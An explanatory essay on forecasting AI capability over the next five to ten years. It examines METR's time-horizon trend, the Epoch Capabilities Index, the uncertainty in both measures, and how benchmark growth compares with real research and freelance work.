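# Exponential growth in AI capability and the unforeseen scenarios of the next five to ten years

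## What a forecast of AI over five to ten years has to answer

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do at a future date, how likely each level of ability is, and what will follow from it. Forecasters extrapolate measured trends, model the forces behind them, poll specialists and write scenarios. A forecast of five to ten years suits decisions that take about that long to show results, such as building a power station, training as a doctor or passing a law that parliament will not revisit soon. Counted from December 2026, that period ends between 2031 and 2036.

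A forecast of AI over the next five to ten years has to answer three questions. Is AI capability growing exponentially, faster than exponentially, or in a burst that will fade? What do experts not know, including what they haven't thought to ask? And what should people do about outcomes that nobody has described? These questions are connected because a decade of fast growth leads to conditions nobody has experienced. The stronger the case for fast growth, the more room a forecast has to leave for surprise.

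The most widely used measure of AI capability is the time horizon, which is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that an AI system has a given predicted chance of completing, usually 50% or 80%. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, computes it mainly from software tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. When METR asked them to design tests for its own research, its staff judged none of the designs good enough, though Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came close. Everyday work inside the AI companies also looks harder than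 METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the 80% time horizon on real research work at OpenAI is one thirty-third of what METR's trend implies for the same models.

### Four shapes of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Its formula is y(t) = y₀ + at, where y₀ is the starting value, t is the time elapsed and a is the amount added per unit of time. If AI systems could do 40-hour tasks today and gained another 40 hours each year, they could do 240-hour tasks after five years.

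Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every period: y(t) = y₀ · 2^(t/d). The doubling time, d, stays the same however large the quantity becomes.

Logistic growth begins like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling. Its formula is y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))), where K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate at the start, and m is the inflection point, when the curve reaches half its ceiling and growth begins to slow. People usually picture a temporary burst this way, although a burst can also end more gently, with a return to a slower exponential.

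Nobody can recognise a logistic curve from its early part. It lies below the matching exponential by the same fraction that it has climbed towards its ceiling. Suppose that time horizons will level off at 2,000 hours, about one year of full-time work. At 40 hours they would be 2% of the way there, and only 2% below a true exponential. Measurements are far too imprecise to detect a gap that small. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in March 2026, after correcting an error in its analysis, METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* declines to fit a logistic curve because the data show no sign of slowing and because tiny changes in them would produce very different ceilings. The absence of slowing is weak evidence that no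 ceiling exists, since a logistic curve far below its ceiling would not yet have slowed visibly.

In superexponential growth, the doubling time keeps getting shorter. For example, on the hyperbola y(t) = y₀ / (1 − t/T), each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the quantity becomes infinite at time T. Milder shortening can have the same result. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months. Some superexponential curves, unlike these two, stay finite at every date. Since no real ability becomes infinite, either growth must depart from such a pattern before the curve reaches infinity, or the measure must stop tracking ability.

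*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) makes a serious case that AI is already speeding up its own development. It predicts that automated AI researchers will probably become so good in 2027 that a company would rather rely on them alone than on the best human team without AI.

### What the doubling time does to the forecast

The arithmetic starts from one working week of 40 hours and counts 2,000 hours as a work-year. Two doubling times have good support. METR (2026) put the doubling time at about 7 months for 2019 to 2025, and Faisal reports that the November update puts it at roughly 3.6 months for recent models. The table adds a case in which the faster pace lasts two more years and then returns to the older one.

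| Doubling time | Task length after 5 years | Task length after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months throughout | 7.6 work-years | 2,900 work-years |
| 3.6 months for two years, then 7 months | 72 work-years | 27,000 work-years |
| 3.6 months throughout | 2,080 work-years | 216 million work-years |

A quantity that doubles every 7 months doubles 8.57 times in five years and grows by a factor of about 380. If it starts at one 40-hour working week, it reaches about 15,200 hours. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it doubles 16.67 times and grows by a factor of about 104,000. Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor, though people tend to expect it only to double the result.

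This can upset a careful forecast within a single year. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted what the 50% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The best model's horizon was then about five hours. Cotra later calculated that the long-run doubling time of 7 months had implied 16 hours, the pace since 2024 had implied 43 hours, and the pace of 2025 alone had implied 54 hours. Cotra's median was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By early March, after the 12-hour reading for Opus 4.6, Cotra thought this forecast was much too low and guessed above 100 hours. November's figure of about a working week is near the top of the January range and well below the March guess, though METR had changed its set of tasks in between.

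Over five years, an error in a forecast's starting point matters less than an error in its growth rate. METR's human completion times are partly estimates, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post by ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the results to allow for that. Plausible errors changed the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction and the doubling time by less than 10%. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 shifts any milestone by about four months in either direction. A 10% change in the doubling time would make it 3.24 or 3.96 months, which gives a five-year multiplier of 375,000 or 36,000.

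The same reasoning applies to Naam's 33-fold gap between METR's trend and real work at OpenAI. If both grew at the same rate, real work would trail the trend by five doublings, or about 18 months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because the real-work figure rose far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations did. If he is right, the two have different doubling times and the delay has no fixed length. For a forecast to 2031, whether the gap is widening matters much more than its size today.

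### Where the scale gives out

The last entry in the table, 216 million work-years, is an absurd length for a task done by one person, but the difficulty begins long before that. A 40-year career holds about 80,000 working hours, which is 2,000 times the present time horizon of 40 hours. The time horizon reaches that length in 3.3 years on the faster trend and 6.4 years on the slower one. Beyond that point, no human expert could complete a task as long as the time horizon within a working life.

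METR counts work as a single task only if it forms a coherent whole that nobody can easily divide into independent pieces. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Cotra borrows another example from a colleague: counting how often a horse comes up in *Anna Karenina* might take one reader ten hours, but 300 readers with a page each would finish in a minute.

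Most very long projects can be at least partly divided into shorter tasks. People can't usefully share out the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on the one before. But a month of software work divides fairly well, and a project of several work-years nearly always should be divided. Cotra therefore suspects that the concept of a time horizon starts to break down at around several weeks of work. If long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, an AI system that reliably handles 80-hour tasks could in principle keep making progress on a project of any size, with some copies managing and others carrying out the tasks. The measured time horizon would then grow superexponentially while the underlying skill improved at an ordinary pace. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers from early 2026, places the same threshold at a year, on the grounds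 that a system that can do year-long tasks might be able to do anything a person can do in that field.

Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because people on a large project rely on a shared sense of the whole that written instructions can't quite capture. Dividing six months of work cleanly enough to do without that shared sense might itself take two months. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will manage projects of any size, but it doesn't give "2,080 work-years" a meaning. A forecaster who arrives at such a figure can conclude that, if the trend holds, AI will be beyond the range of the scale by 2031, but can't tell from the trend line what AI will be able to do at that point.

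### Odds, missing odds and missing outcomes

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight drew the best-known distinction between kinds of ignorance about the future. He used "risk" only for cases in which people can measure the odds. Someone who bets on rolling a six does not know how the die will land but knows the chance is one in six, and a casino can build a business on such odds.

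Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody has odds of that sort. Suppose two friends are thinking about opening a café on an empty corner. They know it will either survive its second year or fail, but one puts the chance of survival at 70% and the other at 30%, and there is no record of earlier cafés on that corner to settle the argument. People tend to dislike uncertainty in itself. Most prefer to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture.

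Unawareness means not having thought of a possibility at all, which is different from judging it improbable. A couple planning a wedding in England for April 2010 might have worried about rain, a late caterer or a family quarrel. Few such couples considered that a volcano in Iceland might strand their guests, as happened that month when its ash closed much of Europe's airspace.

Such things are popularly called "unknown unknowns". Aerospace engineers and American military planners had used the phrase for decades to describe faults and costs that no one foresaw when a project began. It became famous on 12 February 2002, when a reporter asked Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, about the lack of evidence that Iraq was supplying terrorist groups with weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld distinguished known unknowns, the things people know they do not know, from unknown unknowns,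 "the ones we don't know we don't know". The die and the café are both known unknowns, and only the volcano is an unknown unknown.

Most public disagreement about AI is over the odds and date of an event that all sides understand the same way. In January 2026 Cotra gave a 10% chance to the full automation of AI research by the end of the year, and several other forecasters said this seemed a little high. Lifland and colleagues now expect something close to it in 2027. More data or more time can settle this kind of disagreement, and until then a forecaster can represent it honestly by giving a wider range.

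Widening a forecast's range doesn't help with an outcome that is missing from the list. The couple could have raised the chance of rain from 20% to 60% and been no better prepared for volcanic ash. They might have asked someone else, since a volcanologist would have known about Icelandic eruptions and what ash does to aircraft engines. Similarly, some of what is missing from a forecast of AI is already known to people the forecaster hasn't consulted. Nobody has thought of the rest, so the only way to prepare for it is with general precautions. If the couple had paid extra for a venue that would move the date for any reason, they would have been covered against the volcano without having thought of one, though they would have paid the same extra in a year with no eruption.

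## Choosing a measure of AI capability

Nobody can measure AI capability directly, so forecasters must choose a proxy. The main alternative to METR's time horizon is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI fits to each model's results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Plotted over time, the time horizon rises ever more steeply, while the ECI rises in a nearly straight line. The two charts cover largely the same models and years, so they can't both show the true shape of progress.

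### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a METR paper by Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues (2025), introduced the time horizon. The measure is based on task length because AI agents, meaning models that carry out a series of actions on their own, often seem to fail at stringing many steps together more than at any single step (METR's announcement of the paper, 2025). The time an expert needs for a task also strongly predicted whether a model would complete it.

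METR starts by timing people on a collection of tasks, which numbered 228 in January 2026. Most are software jobs, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. As the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, METR recruits software engineers to attempt each task, typically about four times in all. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three engineers succeed in two, four and eight hours and a fourth fails, the task counts as a four-hour task, regardless of how long the fourth worked on it. For 29% of the tasks, METR could not get valid timings and used an expert's estimate instead.

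Each AI model then attempts the same tasks, with repeated runs and no human help. Only success counts, and the time the model takes is ignored. METR fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people time t, and p / (1 − p) is its odds of success. For a given β, a higher α means a more capable model, and β sets how fast the odds fall as tasks get longer. The equation gives a logistic curve that falls as task length increases, and it doesn't describe how AI capability grows over time. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the odds are even. The left side of the equation is then zero, so log₂ h = α/β, or h = 2^(α/β).

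For example, a model with α = 5.48 and β = 0.693, with t in minutes, has a 50% time horizon of four hours, because α/β is 7.91 and 2^7.91 is 240 minutes. With this β, the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. The model's success rate is therefore 94% at 15 minutes (odds of 16 to 1), 80% at one hour (4 to 1), 50% at four hours (1 to 1) and 20% at 16 hours (1 to 4). Its 80% time horizon is one hour.

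Two numbers determine the whole curve fitted to a model's results, so results on tasks of one length can change the estimate at another. *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026) warns that the 80% horizon is not a fully independent measurement, and that it can fall because a model got better at very hard tasks. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) describes a case involving short tasks. If someone edits the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passes every short task it failed, its 50% time horizon drops by about a quarter. The perfect record on short tasks makes the fitted curve steeper, so it reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

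A model with a four-hour horizon is closer to one that reliably completes some four-hour tasks and reliably fails others than to one with a 50% chance of success on each. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if repeated attempts were independent, all of a given model's attempts at a given task would have had the same result in about 60% of cases. The actual figure was 83%. This consistency is useful to somebody deciding what to hand over to an AI system, provided they can find out which tasks the model reliably completes.

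To get a doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon, h, against its release date and fits a straight line. If the line rises by one unit of log₂ h every 131 days, the doubling time is 131 days. METR chose a straight line, but in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) found four curves that fit the points equally well and give very different forecasts.

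### The record and its error ranges

METR has published three main versions of the trend. The last column below converts each doubling time into growth over a year.

| Version | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
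| January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | recent models | roughly 3.6 months | 10 times |

METR's January revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, with an error range of 107 to 161. METR attributes this change mainly to the new mix of tasks, which steepened the trend by cutting the horizons of two versions of the older GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%.

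Kinniment and colleagues changed the tasks again in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, they added tasks that take people far longer and others that are more open-ended, including some that call for judgement. Faisal reported the resulting figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which falls between January's two figures for recent models. The update therefore supports the fast pace but does not show any further speed-up.

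The horizons of individual models are much less certain than the trend. The first five rows of this table come from the January revision, and the last row comes from Cotra.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes | 1.8 |
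| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 5.5 |

The interval for Opus 4.6 covers 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the November pace. It is so wide because the test was nearly too easy for the model. To find where a model's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs tasks well beyond that point, because only tasks the model fails can set an upper limit on its horizon. METR had few such tasks. People had completed only five of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and METR estimated how long the rest would take.

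By June, METR was unable to set an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's ability after running the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks (*Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). METR judged the model to be roughly on trend, partly on evidence that Anthropic supplied.

Small statistical decisions matter more when a model fails few tasks. METR reports in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) that correcting an error in how its fitting procedure handled extreme values cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% while barely changing those of older models. Claude Opus 4.5 has had three official figures because of such changes. In early January 2026, the podcast AXRP (2026) quoted 4 hours 50 minutes in its introduction to an interview with METR's David Rein. METR revised the figure to 5 hours 20 minutes later that month, and in August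 Lewis used 4 hours 53 minutes.

Errors change the trend less than the individual horizons because many of them affect all models alike. If METR's engineers took twice as long as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the slope of the line through them would stay the same. This helps explain why the errors that ErnestScribbler tested changed the horizons far more than the doubling time. Some of these errors bias the horizons in a known direction. Engineers who fail a task would presumably have needed longer to finish it, and accounting for their failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

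ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one bias that might change the doubling time itself. METR may have had stronger engineers do its harder tasks. If so, METR underestimates how long those tasks would take the people who did the easier ones, and horizons have grown faster than it reports. METR has the data that could settle this, and ErnestScribbler has asked for it.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

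A single benchmark is useful for only a short time. Weak models score near zero on it, strong ones near 100%, and it can't separate models at either extreme. The ECI joins many benchmarks into one scale so that, as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts it, people can compare models over time. Lewis gives the formula:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's discrimination, or how sharply it separates models of similar capability. The predicted score depends on the gap between capability and difficulty, much as a chess player's chance of winning depends on the gap between two ratings. If α_b is 1, the predicted score is 27% for a model whose capability is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, 50% for a model whose capability equals it, and 73% and 88% for models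 one and two units above it.

The formula lets Epoch AI compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose an older model scores 88% on an old benchmark and 27% on a new one, and both benchmarks have a discrimination of 1. The model is two units above the old benchmark and one unit below the new one, so the new benchmark is three units harder. A newer model then scores 73% on the new benchmark, which puts it one unit above that benchmark and two units above the older model. It is therefore four units above the old benchmark, and the formula predicts that it would score 98% there, though it has never taken that test. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and discriminations together by finding the values that best match the known scores. Its data cover about 200 models and 50 benchmarks, but most models have taken fewer than half of the benchmarks.

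The formula doesn't fix the zero of the scale or the size of a unit. Epoch AI originally gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and now gives it 150, though its estimate of the model's ability didn't change nearly that much. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 on the present scale.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its newsletter of 11 November, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a score of 174 for Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2, which was above that trend and five points ahead of the previous record, set by GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 later that month. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names these two as the top models on the index.

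Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the ECI rose from 150 to 169. The leading time horizon rose elevenfold in the same period, from 3.6 hours to about a working week, though METR changed its tasks in between. A newspaper could truthfully describe this period as one of steady progress or explosive growth, depending on which measure it used.

### Whether the units are equal

People routinely make claims that depend on the size of the units. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic has progressed about twice as fast on the ECI since October 2025 as before. This means that ability has improved about twice as fast only if a point near the top of the index represents the same amount of ability as a point lower down.

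Lewis argues that no available measure of AI capability meets this condition. The Celsius scale meets it for temperature, since the step from 10°C to 20°C is as large as the step from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because zero on that scale is just the freezing point of water. Statements about ratios need a scale with a true zero, such as Kelvin. The claim that AI capability is growing exponentially is a statement about ratios, so it requires a true zero as well as the equal steps needed to show that progress has sped up.

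METR's scale does have a true zero, since a task can take no time at all. Lewis's objection is that a true zero for task length needn't be a true zero for ability. His argument rests on the close kinship between the two formulas. Because α = β log₂ h, METR's equation can also take this form:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β (log₂ h − log₂ t)

The ECI's formula, rearranged in the same way, is:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = α_b (C_m − D_b)

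The logarithm of the time horizon serves as the measure of capability, and the logarithm of task length serves as the measure of difficulty. If a model's ability on METR's tasks rises by equal steps, the horizon doubles with each step of a certain size. Whether the growth looks straight or explosive on a chart then depends on whether the chart plots the logarithm of the horizon or the horizon itself. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's horizons before comparing their growth with the ECI's.

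Lewis found that even a simple count of completed tasks closely tracks a model's time horizon. Each additional 6% of METR's 228 tasks that a model completes, or about 14 tasks, corresponds to about one doubling of its horizon. By this rule, someone who completed 70% of the tasks would have ten times the time horizon of someone who completed 50%, though few employers would consider them ten times as good an engineer.

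The relationship is a real finding, and Lewis doesn't treat it as true by definition. METR timed its tasks without reference to how well AI did on them, so long tasks could have turned out to be no harder for models than short ones. Lewis's explanation is that the time a person needs seems to grow exponentially with how far a problem exceeds their ability. An adult answers a times-table question in a moment, a child who hasn't learned the table takes much longer, and a question from a doctoral exam in mathematics could take the same adult weeks. Studies of human test-taking support this, since they generally find that differences in ability multiply completion times by a constant factor.

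A task's length also depends on who does it. When METR gave the same maintenance work on its code to its own engineers and to outside engineers it had hired, its own engineers were about ten times faster. Changing only who was timed therefore changed the measured length by more than three doublings on the chart, or about a year of AI progress.

Lewis also shows that treating the time horizon itself as the amount of capability leads to an implausible result. METR estimates a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so by this measure a minor version change that took two and a half months added more capability than the whole previous history of AI. The error ranges for these models are wide, but better measurements wouldn't remove the problem, because any quantity that more than doubles gains more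 in that step than in its entire past.

The relative size of two advances in AI depends on how they are measured. Many people were less impressed by the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than by the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Yet the later step was possibly twice as large as the earlier one on an early version of the ECI, and it is about 30 times as large when measured by time horizon.

Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a system that can take on tasks twice as long might be worth twice as much, whether or not it is twice as intelligent. Lewis grants that this idea isn't crazy, but thinks time horizon is only loosely related to usefulness. During 2025 and early 2026, the time horizons of leading systems rose from about one hour to five, while METR's estimates of AI's effect on programmers' speed went from 20% slower to perhaps 20% faster. Time horizon is a fair measure of the length of software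 tasks an AI system can do, but any conclusion about the system's value needs separate evidence.

The ECI also has a weakness, which is that its units depend on the shape of the curve σ. A logistic curve makes the step from 50% to 73% equal to the step from 73% to 88%, whereas a straight line makes the first step about 1.5 times as large as the second. Epoch AI's researchers tried both, and Lewis reports that they fit the data almost equally well, accounting for 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation in scores. The choice matters a good deal for comparing one release with the next, but less for the broad trend. When Lewis ignored the size of the gaps between models and kept only their ranks, the ranks still had a correlation of about 0.97 with the ECI.

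### The speed-up of 2024

Progress on both measures sped up in 2024, when companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found the same speed-up in a separate index built from mathematics benchmarks, so the three measures seem to confirm one another.

Lewis suspects that these measures share a flaw. Benchmark designers choose tests that separate the models of their day, and from 2024 many of their tests required mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which the new models were good at. On Lewis's figures, benchmarks from 2024 onwards have about one and a half times the discrimination of earlier ones. Steady improvement could look like acceleration if the benchmarks changed just as reasoning models arrived.

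METR's collection is similarly divided. The easiest quarter of its tasks are mostly single short actions, and most of the rest are longer jobs that require many actions in a row. A small improvement in reliability per step makes more difference on the longer jobs. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step job 36% of the time. If it improves to 99% per step, it will complete the job 82% of the time. The score on METR's tasks starts to rise faster at about the point where models have mastered the short actions and start to complete the long jobs.

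The evidence is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it. Newer benchmarks may simply be sharper, in which case the ECI's formula already allows for the difference through α_b. Lewis calls the case far from conclusive. A fourth test, WeirdML V2, did not change partway through, and an index based on it shows no speed-up, which favours the explanation. But Epoch AI points out that WeirdML has only about a year of earlier data, and that it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions companies haven't been training their models for. Forecasters should treat the agreement between the ECI and the time horizon as weaker support than two independent measurements would provide.

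### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes humans, so each doubling of that time makes the task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's data for 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line with a single curve for all the models, which could bend to fit the data but never go down. In their fuller version, each task also has its own difficulty, which they estimate from how all the models performed on it.

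The curve is close to straight over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

To check that they weren't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly held back a fifth of the task families and predicted their results from the rest. Both of their versions did better than the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from models of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons lie between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of these horizons moved outside METR's original error ranges. The old and new methods nearly agree for the strongest models, so the correction changes the earlier part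 of the trend more than the recent part.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted their estimates of each model's ability without converting them into minutes. After they stretched and shifted the scale to fit METR's, the estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match. Their own corrected horizons matched METR's less closely. METR's chart thus seems to plot ability on its tasks very well, but with the wrong labels in minutes for part of the range. This supports Lewis's view that the logarithm of a time horizon is in effect a test score, though it also shows that the score is consistent.

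The two statisticians don't dispute the exponential growth itself. METR doesn't use release dates to estimate a horizon, so the method doesn't force the points to line up when METR later plots them against time.

Their result casts more doubt on the scale's future use than on its past use. METR's January collection stops at tasks of about 30 hours, short of the week-long horizons of November 2026. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty keeps rising evenly with length beyond that point. If month-long tasks turned out to be barely harder than week-long ones, as might happen if they split easily into parts, a small gain in ability would raise a model's horizon from a week to a month within weeks. If difficulty instead rose steeply with length, progress would seem to stall. Extending the trend line to 2031 assumes that neither will happen.

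### What survives

Models can be ranked without knowing the true units of capability. A model with a much higher ECI or a much longer time horizon is very probably better at the kinds of task in the tests, and the best models of late 2026 are far ahead of those of 2024.

METR's trend also holds as a claim about software tasks, and it can be stated without minutes or points. The odds of completing a given software task multiply by a fixed factor every four months or so. This follows from the growth in horizons provided that β is the same for all models, because each doubling of a model's horizon then raises its odds of success on every task in the collection by the same factor. In the worked example above, that factor was two. METR found, as did Nguyen and Fithian, that on nearly every test a common β predicts results at least as well as a separate one for each model. This exponential claim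 has a clear meaning, but it applies to tasks with automatic scoring, not to capability in general.

The doubling time stayed within 10% when ErnestScribbler varied the human times, but it fell by a fifth when METR changed its tasks in January. The choice of tasks is therefore a larger source of error in a forecast than the measurement of human times, and a reasonable range for the recent doubling time is about three months to a little over five.

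Claims about the size of an advance are the least well supported, because no available scale can show that one model is twice as capable as another or that the latest release was the biggest advance ever. An increase in the rate of progress on the ECI is evidence that something has changed, but the doubling of that rate at Anthropic doesn't mean that ability is improving twice as fast.

Predicted dates depend much less on the choice of scale, because rescaling a chart doesn't change when a model first passes a particular test. If the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon both continue in straight lines and keep the same relationship to each other, they give the same date for any milestone, even though a chart of the ECI shows steady growth and a chart of the time horizon shows exponential growth. METR could check a prediction that some model will complete half of a specified set of month-long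 software tasks by the end of 2028, but nobody could check a prediction that AI will be a hundred times as capable by then.

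## Checking benchmark growth against real work

METR's exponential trend describes tasks that a computer can score. Most work needs a human judge, such as an editor who decides whether a report is convincing or a laboratory head who decides whether an experiment was worth running. Forecasts about jobs or research therefore depend on how far the trend applies to such work.

Critics of the trend often conflate the claim that AI does worse on real work than on benchmark tasks of the same length with the claim that it improves more slowly on real work. The first alone would mean that AI's performance on real work trails its benchmark performance by a fixed delay, while the second would mean that the delay keeps growing.

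There are good reasons to expect a lower level of performance on real work than on benchmarks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmark designers often compare new models with older ones instead of with people, that they favour tasks they can grade easily, and that companies sometimes train models for the test. Training could also affect the rate of growth. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a program can quickly check whether an attempt succeeded. According to Newsroom America, it has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction.

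METR's original tasks offered an early test of both claims. Its researchers rated the tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, features that make real work harder, such as scarce resources or conditions that change during the work. In *Against the METR graph*, the critic Nathan Witkin stresses that no model completed more than 30% of the messier half. Kwa and colleagues nevertheless found that models had improved at similar rates on both halves, although their success rates were lower on the messier one.

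Witkin also doubts the growth rate. He estimates that almost two thirds of the tasks in METR's largest group may have leaked into training data in some form. He also suspects that specialists would finish the long tasks much faster than METR's engineers did, which would narrow the range of task lengths and mean that the true doubling time is longer. Evidence from outside METR's collection avoids both problems.

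### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers give much of their daily work to coding agents, so the company can see how well agents do on tasks that somebody wanted done. It groups the tasks by how long it estimates a person would need. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share that agents completed without human help, citing the company's November report.

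| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success varied widely with the type of work. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Both are technical jobs in the same organisation, and the one where agents did worse is programming, which METR's tests mostly cover.

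Working without help is a demanding standard. In an earlier report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But the intern works under human direction. Over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

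Agents that often need help can still be very useful. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people at OpenAI. The median respondent would have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answer makes sense if checking an agent's work takes much less time than doing it.

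The rise from 23% to 46% is an imperfect measure of the agent's improvement, because researchers chose different tasks in March and October. The figures overstate its progress if researchers learned which jobs suit it, but understate it if they became more ambitious. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of ambition among users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Among people with individual accounts, the share who had submitted at least one task that would take an expert more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. But OpenAI's table compares tasks of similar length, and nobody has shown whether the tasks within each length band became harder.

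### Freelance projects and Epoch AI's own work

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes closer to a fixed test. It consists of real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as design, architecture and video. People judge whether an AI agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. At launch, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high-effort setting, and about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

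The growth is easier to compare with METR's in odds than in percentages. The odds of success rose from about 1:39 to about 7:10, a factor of 27, or nearly five doublings in just over a year. In the worked example of METR's formula, the odds on a given task double whenever the time horizon does. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the odds would double three to four times over the same period. Without Fable 5.2, the odds on the freelance projects rose about tenfold, or a little over three doublings, which matches that pace.

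This is the best evidence that fast growth extends beyond software and automatic scoring. However, freelance projects leave out an important kind of judgement, deciding what is worth making, because the client has already done that and written a brief.

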